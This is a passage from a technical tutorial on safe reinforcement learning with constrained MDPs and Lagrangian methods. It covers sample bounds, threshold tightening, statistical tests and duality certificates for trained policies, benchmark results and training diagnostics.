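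Their published rate looks better than the strict bound above because they multiply all totals by 1 − γ, which puts the totals between 0 and 1. If γ = 0.9, an error of 0.01 on that scale is 0.1 on the usual one. Vaswani and colleagues convert the rate to SA/((1 − γ)⁶ζ²α²), which is worse than their own by a factor of 1/(1 − γ).

A robot that could damage itself may have to learn from existing records alone. *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (Chen, Zhang and Wen, 2022) presents an offline algorithm for this case, called DPDL. The difficulty depends on a coverage coefficient C⋆, which limits how much more often the optimal policy visits any state and action than they appear in the data. The data need to cover only an optimal policy well. The bound for primal-dual DPO is more demanding because it also depends on how well the data cover every policy from training.

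DPDL keeps its policy within the region that the data cover and sets κ = 5φα, where φ is the Slater margin multiplied by 1 − γ. With I constraints, and I small compared with SA, it needs on the order of

(S + I) C⋆ / ((1 − γ)⁴ φ² α²)

samples to achieve zero violation and a reward gap of order α. The factor S + I is usually much smaller than SA. It appears because some optimal policy uses at most S + I combinations of state and action, a consequence of the linear program behind the problem. The lower bound of Chen and colleagues is smaller by a factor of 1/(1 − γ) and does not contain φ, so the algorithm is near-optimal only if the margin is not small.

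The developer must supply an upper limit on C⋆. If that limit is too low, the permitted region may exclude the optimal policy, and the guarantee then allows some violation. A variant of the algorithm adapts to an unknown C⋆.

### When the margin is too small

Tightening fails if κ exceeds ζ, because no policy can then meet the stricter threshold. The dual function of the tightened problem has no minimum, and each update raises λ until λ reaches the upper end of its interval. In the backup-action example, the margin is 0.05. With κ = 0.06, the algorithm raises λ past 20 and eventually always takes the backup action, which earns no reward, even though the standard action is safe.

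Even a κ below ζ causes problems, because it reduces the margin to ζ − κ. The general limit on the multiplier then rises to 1/((1 − γ)(ζ − κ)), and the interval for λ has to grow with it. Proofs therefore usually keep κ at or below ζ/2, which at most doubles the limit. Vaswani and colleagues assume κ ≤ ζ/2 directly. DPDL sets κ = 5φα and gets the same bound by requiring α to be at most 1/(10(1 − γ)).

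If no policy satisfies the constraint with a margin, the constraint cannot be tightened. Chen and colleagues prove that no offline algorithm can then guarantee zero violation, so the Slater condition is necessary for that guarantee. Without it, the user has to accept a small violation or relax the threshold.

When the margin is positive but small, tightening can be made to work by first reducing the violation bound. In the treasure problem used by Lu and colleagues, the margin is at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 10, so keeping κ at half the margin requires a violation bound of 0.005. With γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.1, their square-root bound guarantees this only if the dual error is at most about 10⁻⁹, before accounting for sampling error.

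## Checking a trained policy on both counts

The bounds in the earlier sections cover the worst case, and their constants are often too large for judging a single trained policy. After training, a user can measure the policy's constraint violation directly with new runs. These runs can't measure the reward gap because the best safe policy's reward is unknown, but weak duality gives an upper limit on that reward, and therefore on the gap.

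A good policy has to pass both tests. Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2021) likewise require an acceptable solution, with high probability, to have an objective close to the optimal value and satisfy every constraint to within a small tolerance (*Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*). They add that feasibility often takes priority, since an accurate but unfair classifier is of no practical use when fairness is required.

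### Measuring the violation

To estimate the slack, run the policy n times from the starting distribution, add up the discounted safety scores in each run, take the average and subtract b. If sd is the standard deviation of the run totals, a 95% confidence interval is

estimated slack ± 1.96 × sd/√n

The policy passes if the whole interval is at or above zero and fails if the whole interval is below zero. Otherwise the user needs more runs. Every run has to stop at some point, but with γ = 0.9, stopping after 100 steps changes the total by less than 0.0003.

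The formula can be misleading when dangerous runs are rare. If one run in 100,000 ends in disaster, 10,000 runs will most likely contain none, and sd will come out too small. Hoeffding's inequality avoids this by using the range of the totals instead of sd. With γ = 0.9 and 10,000 runs, it gives an interval of ±0.14 on a scale from 0 to 10.

The runs must also be new, because a user who tests many checkpoints and keeps the one that looked safest has partly selected for luck. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates selection from testing. For each of ten random seeds, it uses ten episodes to choose a checkpoint and then 1,000 to test it. The results include the share of episodes in which every state satisfied every constraint, and the largest violation in any episode.

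Even an optimal policy can fail the test. If the constraint binds, the optimal policy's slack is exactly zero, so the interval will nearly always extend below zero, however many runs the user adds. Training against a slightly stricter threshold, as in the previous section, gives the policy some slack under the original threshold, which can help it pass.

### The weak-duality certificate

Let π̂ be the trained policy, s its slack, λ the final multiplier and η the inner error. Weak duality and the definition of η give

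V_r(π⋆) ≤ D(λ) = V_r(π̂) + λs + η

and therefore

**reward gap ≤ λs + η**

The same holds for the regularised reward gap if D and η refer to the regularised problem. With several constraints, the sum of λᵢsᵢ replaces λs. The inequality holds without the Slater condition or strong duality, and λ does not have to be optimal. It omits the −ε term from the identity in the section on the square root, which a user cannot measure without knowing the minimum of D. Omitting this term can only make the limit larger.

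In the two-action example with τ = 0.1, suppose training ends at λ = 1.1 with the exact Lagrangian maximiser, so η = 0. The user draws 10,000 actions, of which 73.1% are safe. The probability of the safe action is then 0.731 ± 0.009, and the slack lies between 0.222 and 0.240. The policy clearly passes the safety test. For the reward, the upper end of the interval gives

regularised reward gap ≤ 1.1 × 0.240 ≈ 0.264

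The true value is 0.242. The dual error accounts for 0.012 of the difference, and the rest comes from using the upper end of the interval.

For the original reward V_r, the limit is λs + η + τH(π̂), where H(π̂) is the entropy of the trained policy. Here the entropy is 0.58, so the limit rises to 0.322. The true gap is 0.231.

At λ = 0.9, the same procedure puts the slack between −0.240 and −0.222, so the policy fails the safety test. The certificate is 0.9 × (−0.222) = −0.200. This correctly shows that the policy earns more than the best safe policy, so a user who checked only the reward gap would accept the unsafe policy.

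### Why the inner error matters

The certificate is useless without a limit on η. In the two-action example without an entropy bonus, suppose that training ends at λ = 0.01 with the always-safe policy. This policy loses 0.5 of reward, but its slack is 0.5, so λs is only 0.005 and the policy looks nearly optimal if η is ignored. Here η is 0.99, because the always-risky policy has a far higher Lagrangian at this multiplier.

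In a small problem with known transition probabilities, a user can limit D(λ) directly. Take any estimate W(s) of the best combined total from each state, for example from the learned value function. Let δ be the largest amount, over all states and actions, by which r(s, a) + λc(s, a) plus the discounted expected value of W at the next state exceeds W(s). If nothing exceeds it, set δ to zero. Adding δ/(1 − γ) to W everywhere satisfies all the inequalities of the dual linear program in the first section. Without an entropy bonus, it follows that

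reward gap ≤ E[W(s₀)] + δ/(1 − γ) − λb − V_r(π̂)

This limit contains no unknown η, but it requires checking every state and action, because one missed state could have a much larger excess. With γ = 0.9, an excess of 0.01 adds 0.1 to the limit.

For a language model with a KL penalty, a user can estimate D(λ) by applying the explicit formula for D to the reference model's responses, then subtract the trained model's regularised reward to bound the reward gap. This estimate of D(λ) tends to be too low because the logarithm of a sample average is, on average, below the logarithm of the true average. The bound can therefore be too small, especially when β is small.

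Deep networks for control have no such formula and far too many states to check. If training again at the same λ from another random seed reaches a Lagrangian that is higher by x, then η is at least x, but no number of such runs gives an upper bound on η. *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Berseth, 2025) proposes an estimator of how far deep policies fall short. An estimate can show that η is probably large, but it can't guarantee that η is small, which the certificate requires. For a deep policy, λs is therefore a useful diagnostic but does not certify a bound on the reward gap.

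### Lagrangian training on benchmark tasks

When no certificate is available, researchers compare methods on simulated tasks. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) reports 2,480 training runs on eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a suite in which simulated robots must avoid hazards or obey speed limits. These tasks set an upper limit on a cost, so the slack is the limit minus the cost. The policies were trained with PPO, a widely used deep reinforcement learning algorithm.

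In 2,000 of the runs, the multiplier stayed fixed at one of 25 values between 0.1 and 10. The other 480 compared three methods at two cost limits per task, with ten seeds each:

- a fixed multiplier chosen from the sweep to suit the cost limit
- the standard gradient update
- a PID update, which Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) introduced in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* and which can respond to the current violation, its accumulated sum and its rate of change.

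The gradient update kept the average cost within the limit in 12 of the 16 settings, and each of the other two methods did so in 9. Where the gradient update exceeded the limit, it did so by at most 11%. The table shows the average return (total reward) and cost in five of the settings.

| Task | Cost limit | Fixed λ: return / cost | Gradient: return / cost | PID: return / cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
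| PointCircle | 25 | 45.2 / 4.8 | 41.8 / 19.9 | 46.1 / 23.4 |
| PointGoal | 10 | 5.8 / 8.5 | 6.6 / 9.1 | 22.3 / 27.5 |
| PointGoal | 25 | 23.8 / 25.5 | 22.8 / 25.5 | 24.7 / 30.8 |
| HopperVelocity | 25 | 1,292 / 6.3 | 1,683 / 24.5 | 1,444 / 26.6 |
| AntVelocity | 400 | 4,023 / 506 | 2,727 / 323 | 2,204 / 377 |

No method was best in every case, and the ranking changed with the cost limit even within a task. Spoor and colleagues tried only one PID setting, which left out the rate-of-change term, so the comparison doesn't show how well PID control works in general.

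Results also varied widely between seeds. On HalfCheetahVelocity with a limit of 400, the fixed multiplier had an average cost of 284 but a standard deviation of 428. With ten seeds, a 95% interval for the average runs from about zero to 590, so the data do not show that this method complies. The data do indicate that the gradient update exceeds the limit of 25 on PointGoal. Its average cost of 25.52 is barely over the limit, but the standard deviation is only 0.56, so the whole interval lies above 25.

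The sweep also gave a curve of return against cost for each task. If training were perfect, the slope of this curve at a given limit would be the optimal multiplier λ⋆. On PointCircle the curve is steep up to a cost of about 20 and nearly flat after that, so a moderate change in the limit changes λ⋆ a lot. Spoor and colleagues therefore recommend testing every method at several limits, such as 15 and 40 for PointGoal.

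The HopperVelocity curve is steep, then flatter between costs of about 25 and 300, then steep again. The best achievable curve cannot have this shape, because mixing two policies can reach any point on the straight line between their results. Where the plotted curve dips below such a line, the cause must be imperfect training, the network's limits or the smoothing of noisy averages.

### Signs of trouble during training

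Many failures can show up in the training log before any formal test. In a healthy run, λ rises while the policy violates the constraint and falls once the policy satisfies it. Du and colleagues observed this pattern in the adaptive version of their language-model method.

A reward far above that of every known safe policy is the sign of failure most easily mistaken for success. By the inequality between reward and violation in the first section, a policy that earns x more than the best safe policy has a violation of at least x/λ⋆. On PointGoal with a cost limit of 10, the PID runs earned more than three times as much reward as the others and had almost three times the permitted cost. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) reports a similar case on a harder version of the task with a cost limit of zero. CUP earned the highest reward, 7.2, at an average cost of 110, while the paper's own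 method earned 2.4 at a cost of 18. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise reports that PCPO and IPO got better returns but found no compliant policy.

A policy usually violates its constraint because the multiplier λ starts too low or rises too slowly. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for a safe reinforcement learning library, warns that a small initial value or learning rate for λ can lead to violations, and a large one to low reward. The user should first check that the learner receives the cost at all, then raise λ or its learning rate and train for longer.

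If the slack keeps changing sign, the policy and the multiplier are oscillating in response to each other. Elenter and colleagues saw this in their fairness experiment on criminal records, where they trained a network with 64 hidden units for 400 iterations and limited the average KL divergence to 0.001. Accuracy settled about halfway through. After that, each constraint except the last was violated on 30% to 45% of the iterations, and at least one was violated on 85% of the iterations shown. Although each constraint held most of the time, stopping at an arbitrary point would very likely have produced an unfair model.

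Smaller multiplier steps, an entropy bonus, a penalty on the multiplier or an augmented Lagrangian can damp the swings. PID control can also help, but the evidence is mixed. Stooke and colleagues reported better performance and less sensitivity to settings, while the experiments in *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID and the ordinary update, even after much tuning. With several constraints, *LOCU* (2026) found that only a narrow range of PID settings followed the cost limits stably. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a controller that also estimates and cancels disturbances, and reports less oscillation in simulation.

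Swings can also lower reward without causing any violation on average. *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs* (2026) studies a problem whose cost varies periodically. When the learner's oscillation locked to this cycle, the average constraint still held, but the return fell from 0.248 to 0.227. PID control recovered only about a quarter of the lost return.

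A multiplier often sticks at its upper limit because the limit is below λ⋆ or because no policy that the model can represent meets the threshold. Training a policy for safety alone, as Jain and colleagues do to bound λ⋆, can distinguish the two cases. If that policy meets the threshold, the remedy is to raise the limit on λ. If it does not, the remedy is to use a larger model or relax the threshold, although poor training can also make a feasible threshold look infeasible.

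Practitioners often set the limit by experiment. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 in each environment and sets the limit to the largest value before the average return falls to 75% or less of the return at λ = 0. The resulting limits range from 1 to 30. The average multiplier then peaked at 25% to 46% of the limit and slowly declined. But the rule is based only on return, so it does not ensure that the limit exceeds λ⋆.

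With a cost limit of zero, a rising multiplier λ is normal. Costs are never negative, so the slack is never positive and the standard update can only raise λ or leave it unchanged. Wagner and colleagues point out that the result depends heavily on the initial value of λ, because a multiplier that starts too high never comes down.

Positive slack with a large multiplier suggests excessive caution. At the optimum, λ⋆ times the slack s is zero, so a large λs means training has not finished or has overshot. In the HopperVelocity row of the table, the fixed multiplier left three quarters of the cost allowance unused and earned 23% less reward than the gradient update. On PointCircle it left even more unused but earned only 2% less than the PID update, so a large slack does not always mean a large loss of reward. The remedy is to lower λ and continue training. If the policy then jumps to a violation,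 the model may be unable to represent anything in between, and an augmented Lagrangian is a better choice.

Finally, a log may show compliance only as an average over many checkpoints. Spoor and colleagues average return and cost over the last 5% of 35 million training steps, so each figure in their comparison pools many successive policies. Such an average can meet the limit even if half of the policies violate it. The user should test the specific policy that will be deployed. If no single checkpoint passes, a method that guarantees its final policy is better.

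### Average limits, limits on every run, and actual harm

A policy that passes the test for V_c may still produce many high-cost episodes. If the average cost of an episode is at most 25 and costs are never negative, up to a quarter of episodes can have a cost of 100 or more. Wagner and colleagues consider average limits suitable for wear or battery use, but not for collisions between a robot and people, where a single violation may be catastrophic.

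Averages can rank methods in the wrong order for such cases. On a task called Car Circle, Wagner and colleagues measured an average cost of 27 for a PID method and 18 for TRPO-Lagrangian, yet 91% of the PID method's episodes had no violation, compared with 81% for TRPO-Lagrangian. *Saute RL* reports that in its Car Goal experiment, PID had a lower average cost than TRPO-Lagrangian (13.7 against 16.7) but a higher 99% quantile (83 against 64). The paper's own method adds the remaining safety budget to the state, so that the policy can become more careful as the budget runs out. Its average cost was 0.2 and its 99% quantile was zero, with slightly less reward.

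A limit that must hold on every run can be tested by counting the runs that break it. If none of n independent runs breaks the limit, the probability that a run will break it is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. So 10,000 runs without a violation put that probability below 0.03%, but they cannot show that it is zero. In experiments by Wagner and colleagues, no method came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks, even though all were trained to keep the cost at zero.

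The constrained MDP can limit the probability of a bad run. Each run gets a total safety score of 1 if it is acceptable throughout and 0 otherwise, and the average score must be at least 0.999. In a problem with many steps, the state must record whether a violation has already occurred. All the bounds still apply, but the Slater margin is at most 0.001, so the general limit on the multiplier is at least 1,000 times the range of the reward.

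The difference matters for language models too, because a very safe response can offset a harmful one in an average score. If the average cost must be at most zero, a model that gives nine responses with a cost of −5 and one with a cost of 20 still meets the limit, since its average is −2.5.

A low cost may also mean that the policy does very little. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) tested this in a driving simulator. It compared PPO-Lagrangian with a version that also uses scores from CLIP, a model that rates how well an image matches a description, such as a car about to crash. The limit on average cost was 25, and an episode counted as a catastrophe if its cost exceeded 100. In the densest traffic, over 500 episodes for each method, the CLIP scores reduced the catastrophe rate from 31.6% to 19.4%. Without them, the catastrophes alone were enough to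 push the average cost above 31.6, so PPO-Lagrangian also exceeded the limit.

However, 28.6% of the new method's episodes had no cost and a return below 20, compared with 5.2% before, so some of the improvement may come from less active driving. The size of the effect is also uncertain. Tetteh and Fleming resampled the ten training seeds and got a 95% interval of 3.2 to 21.8 percentage points for the reduction. Two sets of runs with the same settings differed by 8.2 points. Running more episodes per policy would not narrow this interval much, because most of the variation comes from training.

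All these tests rely on the safety score being correct. In the language-model experiments, the score usually comes from a model trained on human judgements, so a policy can satisfy the constraint and still do harm that the score doesn't detect. If the score overstates the safety of the policy's own responses by e on average, the true safety total is e lower than the measured one. The score's accuracy on the original data is a poor guide to e, because training favours responses that the score rates too highly. Having people judge a fresh sample of the finished model's responses gives a better estimate. If they find 20 harmful responses among 500, the estimated harmful share is 4%, with a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 6%.

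The driving study shows that a plausible score can fail. On a separate racing task, Tetteh and Fleming found no rise in the CLIP scores during the 40 steps before each collision, although the prompts described an imminent crash.
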